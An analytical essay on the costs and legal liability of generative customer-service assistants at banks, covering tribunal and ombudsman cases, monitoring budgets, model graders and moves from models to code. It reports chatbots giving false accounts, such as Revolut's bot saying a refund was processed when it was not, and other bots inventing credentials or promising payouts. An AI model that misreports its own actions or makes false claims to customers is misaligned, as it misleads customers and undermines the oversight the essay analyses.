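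A generative assistant adds the most work to the search for other customers who received the same promise. If a scripted bot had made the promise, one database query would find them all, because the wording is always the same and the log shows who reached that screen. A generative assistant may have written "within ten business days" to one customer, "by 21 April" to another and "in about two weeks" to a third. A search for "ten business days" would miss the last two, and would also return correct replies that go on to mention the 45-day limit.

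So the bank has to search by meaning, probably with a model grader that reads each stored reply and decides whether it promised ten days without mentioning the exception. It helps to narrow the search first to customers who waited longer than ten business days. At 2% of conversations, about 67,000 people reported an unrecognised payment in those eight months. Suppose the dispute system shows that 6,000 of them waited that long, and that the assistant had misled 500 of those. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 450 of the 500, along with 110 customers who had received a correct reply. If people then read a random 300 of the 5,440 conversations it did not flag, they would find about three more misled customers, which would show that the grader had missed some. Reading all 5,440 at a minute each would take about 90 hours, which seems worthwhile to find the other 50.

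Narrowing the search to customers with relevant records fails when the error prevented those records from being created. If the assistant told customers that they didn't need to report small payments, those customers have no dispute on file. The bank would have to search all 3.3 million conversations from the period, and the same grader would raise more than 65,000 false alarms.

Finally, the bank corrects the information and compensates customers according to how they acted on it. A customer who only waited has lost little, but one who assumed after ten days that the matter was closed and spent the money the bank had credited may have gone overdrawn when the bank took it back.

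### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The case concerns an airline, but a bank could easily find itself in the same position.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The bot replied that he could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, as long as he did so within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

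Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted the bot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee also said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to treating the bot as a separate legal entity. He held that the bot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that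 customers had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another, and should not have to check them against each other. Finally, Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that what it told a customer was accurate, and that the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision appears to contain two slips of $10, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The fares and taxes it lists give damages of $670.88.)

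Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, though people often cite the case as a warning about generative AI. The chat took place about three weeks before the public release of ChatGPT, and the reply was a tidy text with a link, so a person may well have written it in advance. If so, the failure was in approving the script. Anyone who compared it with the linked page could have caught the error, and the airline could have counted everyone who received it, though the decision doesn't show whether it tried.

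### Cases from banks

The most detailed public accounts from banking come from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. In one case, *DRN-6062372*, a Revolut customer asked the company's chatbot in September 2025 to turn loyalty points into cash. The bot correctly valued 1,119 points at £22.38. Four days later it valued the same points at £1,119, and when the customer accepted, it said it had processed the refund, although it had not. The bot withdrew the statement a few hours later, but a human agent then told the customer that the £1,119 was on its way.

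The ombudsman did not make Revolut keep the promise. His principle was to put the customer where he would have been without the mistake, which meant he should have £22.38. He also thought the customer probably knew the new figure was wrong, since he had seen the right one and was quick to ask whether the new one was binding. Revolut had paid £50 for the trouble, and the ombudsman raised this to £100.

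He applied much the same principle as the Canadian tribunal but reached the opposite result, because Moffatt had spent money relying on the bot's reply and the Revolut customer hadn't. He gave no cause for the error in his decision. Whatever the cause, the bank could have prevented both false statements by using code to insert the cash value and to confirm the refund only after it existed.

In April 2025, Revolut's "AI Chat Assistant" told a customer that if his dollar balance could not cover a purchase, Revolut would use up the dollars and convert only the shortfall from pounds. Revolut instead took the whole £30.32 from his pounds, which he discovered when his dollar balance did not change. In *DRN-5687237*, the Financial Ombudsman Service considered an apology and a free upgrade enough. That seems fair for one customer, but the same answer could have misled anyone with balances in two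 currencies, and the decision does not cover them.

Santander could not produce a customer's conversation with its chatbot, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5841033*. The customer did not have his card and had tried to get its full number from the chatbot, then by phone. Santander kept chats only if the customer had logged in first, and did not record calls until a person answered. The ombudsman accepted the customer's account but rejected his complaint, because he could have found the number online or at a branch. If the dispute had been about when he reported a stolen card, the ombudsman could have decided against the bank because it had no record of the chat.

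Scripted systems fail too, but the causes are easier to find. Nationwide asked customers to choose the reason for a card dispute from a drop-down menu. Anyone reading the menu could see that it had options for faulty goods and for goods or services that never arrived, but none for a service that the seller had misdescribed. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5240009*, Nationwide argued that it had simply processed the reason the customer selected, but the ombudsman was not persuaded that it had done enough to help her choose.

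Being able to identify everyone who heard a faulty script helps only if somebody does it. Barclays admitted that a script its staff read to people opening certain products was wrong. A customer said it had been wrong for ten years and asked how many people had heard it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5671811*, the ombudsman explained that she could not consider how the bank had treated others, and the customer got no compensation because he had spotted the error himself. Barclays could have traced the people affected more easily than a bank with a generative assistant could, at least if it kept records of who opened those products. But an ombudsman's decision about one customer won't make either bank look for the others.

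Keyword-era bots can also be hard to diagnose from outside. In *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*, Hogg (2025) reported that an older bot told a customer who asked about merging two Virgin Money savings accounts, "Please don't use words like that." The bank said that there was "more at work than just single word exception", so a list of banned words, the obvious explanation, may not fully account for the reply. The bank removed the bot after the customer posted a screenshot on LinkedIn.

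### Insurance and healthcare

The few public cases in insurance are minor. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5285317*, Aviva's chatbot sent a customer to a "Details" tab that he could not find. A human agent explained that the tab would appear only after his home insurance renewed, and added that the bot sometimes got things wrong. A full timestamped transcript helped Aviva defeat his main complaint, that the agent had been obstructive. The bot's instruction may have been correct for most of the year, so a tester with an account outside its renewal period could have followed it successfully.

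Another complaint against Aviva shows how wrong information could do more harm. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5985158*, a couple were told in an online chat that the vehicle licensing agency would contact Aviva about their new registration within 72 hours. That was incorrect, and they could not use the car in the meantime. A person may have written the message, though, so the case is weak evidence about bots.

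The one detailed court ruling in healthcare concerns a clinic's advertising. Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website. On 3 April 2025, somebody asked it whether the company's two directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot answered yes. When asked again in different words, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and then specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had any specialist qualification, and the last two titles do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent the company a warning letter a week later, and then sued.

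The company said it could not establish the cause. It might have been the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination. A supplier had built the bot using only the company's website and FAQs. These did not claim that the directors were specialists, but the website had advertised that some employed doctors were. The model may have attributed their qualification to the directors. The company could have tested that explanation if it had kept the passages from each conversation on file.

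Aesthetify switched the bot off and fixed it by instructing the model to answer neutrally and by blocking replies containing the word "Facharzt", German for a medical specialist. The word filter stops the three known wordings, but it would presumably also block true answers about doctors who are specialists and let through a false claim such as "a fully qualified plastic surgeon".

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for any further violation. The company also had to pay €260 for the warning letter, plus interest, and the costs of the case. The ruling was not yet final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

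Nationwide's case is not in the table because the failure was an option missing from a menu, not a wrong statement.

| Failure | Who noticed | Did records show the cause? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund advice | The customer | No; the airline did not explain the bot | Air Canada, C$812.02 |
| Revolut's points refund | The customer, while chasing the payment | The chats showed what it wrote; the decision gives no cause | Revolut, £100 |
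| Revolut's currency advice | The customer | Same | Revolut, an upgrade worth £23.97 |
| Santander's unhelpful chat | The customer | No record of the chat | Nobody |
| Barclays' script | A customer, during the call | Yes, the script | Nobody |
| Virgin Money's rebuke | The customer, on LinkedIn | The bank published no full explanation | Nobody |
| Aviva's missing tab | The customer | Largely; the tab was hidden before renewal | Nobody |
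| Aesthetify's false titles | A consumer association | No; the company said it could not tell | Aesthetify, €260 plus costs |

In each of these cases, someone outside the company found the failure first. An outsider also exposed Tessa's diet advice, in an Instagram post, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). The pattern exists partly because failures that companies catch themselves rarely become public.

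### Why there are so few reports

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review in February that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms were using it. The assistants may work well, but complaints may also be few because a customer has to notice the error, complain to the firm, reject its answer and persist before an ombudsman publishes anything. Suppose an assistant misleads 1,000 people a year. If half of them notice, a tenth of those complain, and the firm settles 95% of the complaints, two or three cases reach the ombudsman. Customers who never learn that they had a right to a refund do not appear in the firm's complaint records or the ombudsman's.

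The ombudsman service also asked the FCA to set clear expectations for record keeping, how customers reach a human, and explaining how AI contributed to an outcome. Without such records, a complaint about an assistant may look like an ordinary complaint about poor service.

In the United States, contracts can keep disputes out of public view. In a June letter posted on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, lawmakers urged Bank of America to remove a new clause from its online banking agreement that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The National Consumer Law Center's *Customers Should Opt-Out or Switch Banks Unless BoA Restores Access to Courts* reported that 25 groups had condemned the change, objecting among other things that it forces customers into "closed-door proceedings". These groups are campaigners, but private proceedings almost certainly produce fewer published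 rulings. Health complaints are often private for better reasons, since patients may not want their symptoms described in a judgment.

### Whether a warning is enough

Many assistants carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. The best argument for giving these notices legal weight comes from a Chinese case, described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A general-purpose AI app gave a user wrong information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected his claim in December 2025. It held that the promise did not express the company's intention and that he could not reasonably rely on it. The company had displayed prominent warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy,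 and nobody could check every possible answer.

The German court rejected Aesthetify's similar argument that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges saw no evidence that people do this. They thought many customers trust machines more than humans, and that the company would hardly have used a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

These rulings are fairly consistent. A company that offers a general-purpose app cannot check everything the app might say about every university, but a clinic knows its own doctors' qualifications and should expect questions about them. A bank likewise knows its own dispute deadlines, so a general warning is unlikely to protect it much when its assistant gets one wrong. The Chinese court also suggested a higher standard for services involving health. The German judges did not decide what happens if a user provokes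 a false answer with a leading question, which matters to banks because some customers will try this.

Specific correct information may count for more than a warning. The ombudsman ruled partly on the basis that the Revolut customer had already read the right figure. Air Canada's link did not help its case, perhaps because Moffatt could reasonably assume that the bot's summary matched the page.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, for what their website chatbots tell customers. That goes a little beyond the Canadian ruling against Air Canada, which was based on a lack of reasonable care. A bank that had tested its assistant on dispute deadlines, monitored it and corrected errors quickly would at least have some evidence of reasonable care, whereas Air Canada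 offered none. DLA Piper had found no comparable decision in the United States by June 2026.

### Passing the bill to vendors or customers

The argument for holding a bank responsible is that it chose to put the assistant in front of customers, who have no contract with the vendor that built it. The bank might reply that the vendor should pay because it knows the system better and can repair it for all its clients at once. In Hamm, though, the judges treated the supplier's conduct as Aesthetify's own, and took the ease of the repair as proof that Aesthetify had enough control over the bot. California's AB 316, which DLA Piper also describes, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault.

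The bank can then try to recover the money from its vendor, if the contract allows. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, a blog post by a company with an interest in the subject, quotes terms from the software firm Docker that disclaim all liability for anything an AI agent does, produces or omits. A bank that signs such terms will probably bear the whole cost. With better terms, the bank still needs release numbers and test results from before and after the vendor's update to prove that the update caused the false statements.

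Major US banks have also begun to warn customers that they could be responsible for mistakes made by AI agents, as Michelle reported in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). PromptArmor quotes Chase's terms, which hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". These terms concern agents that customers deploy themselves, so they should give a bank no defence when its own assistant states the wrong deadline.

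A bank's assistant may have to handle a dispute over a payment made by the customer's own shopping agent. The Consumer Bankers Association, the US retail banks' trade group, warns that the federal limits on consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers may not apply when an agent is involved. A customer who hands over a card or its details may have authorised whatever follows. Suppose the customer's agent made the $480 purchase without asking. "I never made it" would be true from the customer's point of view, but the bank might say that the customer had given the agent permission to pay. The bank's assistant would need to ask whether any software had access to the card, and record the answer, before anyone could decide who should bear the loss.

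## What the recovered assurance costs, and what it buys

A bank that wants to find its assistant's failures before customers do has to pay people to write tests, read conversations and respond to alarms. The budget below estimates the cost of that work for the assistant with 5 million conversations a year. Most of its prices and times are assumptions, meant to show which items matter.

### A yearly budget

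An hour of staff time costs $40, including overheads. For the launch test, staff write 3,000 separate cases, at 15 minutes each. If the assistant passes them all, the bank can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. The models that play the customer, answer and grade cost 20 cents a conversation. People read about 600 of the conversations to check the grader. At NatWest, Atreya and colleagues found that their model grader agreed with people 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration.

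Staff also read a random 1% of live conversations, spending three minutes on each, which seems about right. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer service on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, reports an average of 14 messages and 202 words per chat. Reading that takes about a minute, which leaves two minutes to compare the assistant's claims with the bank's records. At the pace Chan and colleagues report for Tessa's transcripts, 20 seconds each, reviewers would finish the whole sample in about 270 hours, but they would not have time to check a dispute deadline.

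The bank approves 12 releases a year. Each takes 95 hours of staff time, including time spent on 200 fresh test cases, and costs $600 in model fees. The alarms come from the text checker that flags 90% of bad replies and 2% of good ones.

| Item | Assumption | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch test | 3,000 cases, plus reading 600 conversations | 780 | $32,000 |
| Retests after updates | 12 a year | 1,140 | $53,000 |
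| Review of live conversations | 50,000 at three minutes | 2,500 | $100,000 |
| False alarms | 1,990 a day at four minutes | 48,400 | $1,937,000 |
| Real alarms | 450 a day at four minutes | 10,950 | $438,000 |
| Running the text checker | A tenth of a cent per reply | – | $37,000 |
| Log storage | 20 kilobytes per reply, kept for two years, at $1 per gigabyte a month | – | $18,000 |
| Total | | about 63,800 | about $2.6 million |

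False alarms account for about three-quarters of the total. The hourly rate scales nearly every item but doesn't change which ones are large. Of the things the bank can choose, the checker's false alarm rate affects the total most, with each percentage point costing about $970,000 a year. Doubling the live review would add only $100,000. A launch test large enough to show a failure rate below 0.01% would add about $286,000, mostly for writing cases. Storage adds little, even at a price far above what cloud companies usually charge.

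The bank could stop reading alarms and have its software send a fallback text instead. But if every customer who got the fallback then asked for a person, the bank would save almost nothing. Taobao's staff spent about 248 seconds of active time on each chat.

The bank would do better to run the checker only on the 2% of conversations about unrecognised payments. If alarms are spread evenly, they would then cost about $48,000, and the whole budget would fall to about $250,000, or 5 cents a conversation instead of 52. The bank would lose the check on all other conversations, so the choice depends on how much catching an error is worth. Running the checker on everything costs about $15 for each bad reply it stops, which is cheap for a wrong dispute deadline but expensive for a clumsy sentence about opening hours. If the assistant improves until only 0.05% of its replies are bad, the cost per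 bad reply stopped rises to about $123, because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

Checks also make customers wait. A checker that takes half a second adds less than four seconds to a conversation, but a logical checker that takes ten seconds would add more than a minute. If 2,440 replies a day were each held for four minutes so that staff could read them first, customers would spend nearly twelve times as long in total waiting for staff as for the half-second checks.

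### Moving work from the model to code

A bank can reduce some of these costs by giving the model less to do. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this with AI agents that handle faults in its cloud network. When a fault is new, an agent investigates freely but pauses for approval before changing anything. After at least ten successful runs, with no safety violations and the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the system can turn the procedure into fixed steps in which a model only interprets or classifies information. After at least 50 successful runs in that form, a person reviews a version written entirely in code, which then runs without a model.

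Over eight months, the share of runs handled by coded workflows rose from zero to about 45%. Hybrids handled another 30%, and agents still handled the remaining 25%. The cost of agents per incident fell by more than 70%, but the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on agents fell by about 40% or more.

The reported saving did not come from a controlled comparison, but its size is plausible. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for), a hybrid run 1,000 to 5,000, and a coded run none. At the midpoint of each range, the new mix would use about 72% fewer tokens per incident than agents alone. The saving presumably leaves out the time engineers spend reviewing the code.

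A bank would need stricter thresholds, because fifty successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. Success is also easier to recognise in a network, where a fault either goes away or doesn't, than in a dispute that the assistant may have filed under the wrong reason. The code is based on what the agent usually did rather than on the written policy, which is what Compiled AI uses.

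When a coded workflow fails, Microsoft's system automatically hands the job back to a model. This happened when a software update to some equipment changed the format of a command's output. The model processed the new format, and the system later returned the job to code. This fallback seems sensible for reading network data. In the $480 dispute, it would restore the model's discretion just when something unexpected had happened, so the bank should send those cases to a person instead.

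Some steps don't need a model. In *Doing Less with More*, Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth (2026) compared seven ways of evaluating 1,000 arithmetic expressions, such as 78 × (186 − 172). Ordinary code got all of them right, taking seven millionths of a second for each. The best model answering directly got 92.9% right and took about 22,000 times as long. The best model with calculator tools got 99.9% right but took 6.8 seconds per expression, nearly a million times as long as the code. The version with tools also took more work to build, with 259 lines of code against 23.

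The models were small, and adding numbers is close to the most favourable task for code, so the ratios are a poor guide to tasks like writing a reply to a customer. But handling a dispute does involve this kind of arithmetic, such as counting ten business days from the date of a report. If the bank did one such calculation per conversation, the slowest method would need about 9,500 hours of computing a year and ordinary code about 35 seconds. Tools also made some models worse. One model's score fell from about 74% to 21% or less, mostly because it called the calculator and then answered in a sentence instead of giving just the number.

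Sorting messages is a closer case because it requires interpreting language. *The Embedder's Dilemma*, cited by Garimella and colleagues, compared a large language model with a much smaller model that turns text into numbers. The two scored almost the same on a set of language tasks, but the large model cost $154 to run and the small one 11 cents. A bank that only needs to file a message under one of 77 intents should test the small model first.

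### What it takes to supervise a therapy bot

Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows how much human attention a riskier assistant can need. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

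Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that by the end of the trial, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder. Some of these users would have improved anyway, so the better evidence is that they improved significantly more than the comparison group. Because people in that group were on a waiting list and got no treatment from the trial, the results can't show whether Therabot is better than a therapist or a scripted bot.

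Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once every 1,000 messages. That rate might be tolerable for many subjects in a bank, but here each case could involve somebody in danger. Heinz told Dartmouth that a study team has to be ready to intervene, possibly right away.

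Suppose a health organisation gave the bot to 10,000 patients and had staff read everything. At the trial's rates, patients would send 2.6 million messages and staff would intervene about 2,600 times. If a message and its reply take ten seconds to read, and an intervention takes half an hour, staff would need about 8,500 hours. At $100 an hour for clinical staff, that is roughly $85 a patient, far less than weekly sessions with a therapist. Night cover would raise the figure, because some patients wrote in the middle of the night. Full human review may therefore be affordable for therapy, but it is too expensive for bank chats, where one conversation is worth a few dollars at most.

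Building the bot was expensive too. Tomasi (2025), in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*, reports that more than 100 people put over 100,000 hours into it. At the bank's rate of $40 an hour, that would be more than $4 million.

### What customers gain from the switch

The makers of Woebot ran a more direct comparison in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). They gave 160 adults either a rule-based or a generative version of the same product for two weeks in 2023. Each version restated the user's problem and asked whether it had understood. Users said yes 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% of the time with the rule-based one.

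That is a large gain on what scripted bots do worst. But users were about equally satisfied with both versions, and the trial did not test whether either one relieved symptoms. All the researchers worked for the company. Two reviewers read each of the 2,207 generated replies afterwards and found no violations of the rules they had set, though one reply told a user with a hangover that drinking "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Reviewing every reply this way would be hard at the bank, whose assistant writes that many in about half an hour.

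Wang and colleagues report a much larger experiment, which compared an AI system with human agents. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 service workers either to answer all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI system on the simplest ones, which made up about 6% of the total. Those simple chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. But customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

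The AI system finished only 35% of its chats without a human taking over. When staff took over because software detected that a question was beyond the system, ratings held up, although the chat took 19% longer than one handled by a person throughout. When the takeover came only after software detected that the customer was frustrated, the chat took 41% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points, and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Staff also put less effort into those chats. A bank should therefore offer the $480 customer a person early, and should account for the longer chats after takeovers before claiming a saving. Today's models would probably need fewer takeovers than a system from 2024.

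In an FCA experiment reported in *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked 9,305 UK adults to choose a savings account for an imaginary saver. One group read questions and answers written by people, a second could also open a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. In the first group, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no real difference, but the share was 12 percentage points lower among people who had only the chatbot.

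This result is limited because the chatbot only displayed replies that a model had written and researchers had selected beforehand, and participants could ask only three fixed questions. According to the annexes to the FCA's *Money talks* (2025), about a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance. That doesn't fully explain the result, since even those who asked it at least one question did worse (40%) than the average reader of the page. In effect, the FCA tested a small bot with approved replies, and those replies could have passed prior approval while serving customers worse than a plain page. People who had used the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

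Evidence from live banking assistants comes mostly from companies that sell them. Backbase reports on seven months of conversations at a large US credit union, where its model raised the share of resolved queries by 7.1 percentage points and satisfaction from 59.5% to 62.9%. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* reports about 80% automated resolution for the Dutch bank's assistant. To use such a figure, an approver would need to know what the previous bot resolved, and whether the count of resolved queries includes customers who gave up, such as the $480 customer who reads a sympathetic reply and closes the chat without opening a dispute.

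Still, the smaller figure can show whether the budget is worth paying. At $40 an hour, Taobao's 248 seconds of staff time cost $2.76 a chat. If the new assistant resolved an extra 7.1% of the bank's conversations, staff would handle 355,000 fewer chats a year, saving about $980,000. That easily covers the $250,000 budget but falls far short of the $2.6 million one. For staff savings alone to pay for the larger budget, the assistant would have to resolve 19 percentage points more conversations than the old bot, compared with less than two for the smaller budget. These comparisons leave out the cost of running the assistant and the value to customers of getting their money back.

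### When a script is still cheaper

Testing all 243 paths of a five-question dispute menu takes about eight hours and costs $320. The model's launch test costs $32,000 and still leaves a possible failure rate of 0.1%. For the same money, the bank could test about a hundred such scripted procedures, and each would work every time for customers who reach it. Requests such as freezing a card, checking a balance or opening a dispute are common and have exact rules, so a script is the cheaper way to ensure the right action. The bank may still want a model to direct customers to the right procedure, and would then have to pay for some sampling.

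Scripts are expensive for rare questions. If a reply takes four hours to write, approve and test, it costs $160, and the question has to come up about 58 times a year before the script is cheaper than having a person answer. There may be thousands of questions rarer than that, about travel dates, odd fees or a statement that looks wrong. A model can answer many of them from approved sources without anyone writing a new reply. For a question that is both rare and serious, such as one about a payment made by a customer's son, a person is probably the best value, because preparing either kind of bot costs more than the conversation.

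### Why smaller firms pay more

A credit union with 50,000 conversations a year, a hundredth of the bank's number, needs the same 3,000 test cases to show the same failure rate, because the margin of error depends on the number of tests, not the number of customers. If it also retests 12 releases, the two items still come to about $85,000, or $1.69 a conversation. That is more than half the cost of having a person handle the chat. The bank's cost is less than 2 cents a conversation.

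Reviewing live conversations has the same problem. A 1% sample gives the bank 50,000 conversations to read and the credit union 500. If reviewers find no failures, the bank can claim a failure rate below 0.006%, but the credit union can only claim one below 0.6%. The credit union could reasonably accept a weaker claim, since a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 50 bad conversations a year there and 5,000 at the bank. But at that rate, each of its members would still run the same risk as each of the bank's customers.

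Institutions can share part of this cost. *FinRAG‑12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes the Backbase model, which more than 40 financial institutions use. Excluding data preparation, the training run cost $1,800, a small fraction of the price of the launch test. Backbase could test the model's general skills once for all its clients, but each client has to test the answers that depend on its own fees, products and documents. Tests of debit card disputes are better suited to sharing because Regulation E sets the same deadlines for every US credit union, so a group of credit unions could split the cost of one set of test cases.
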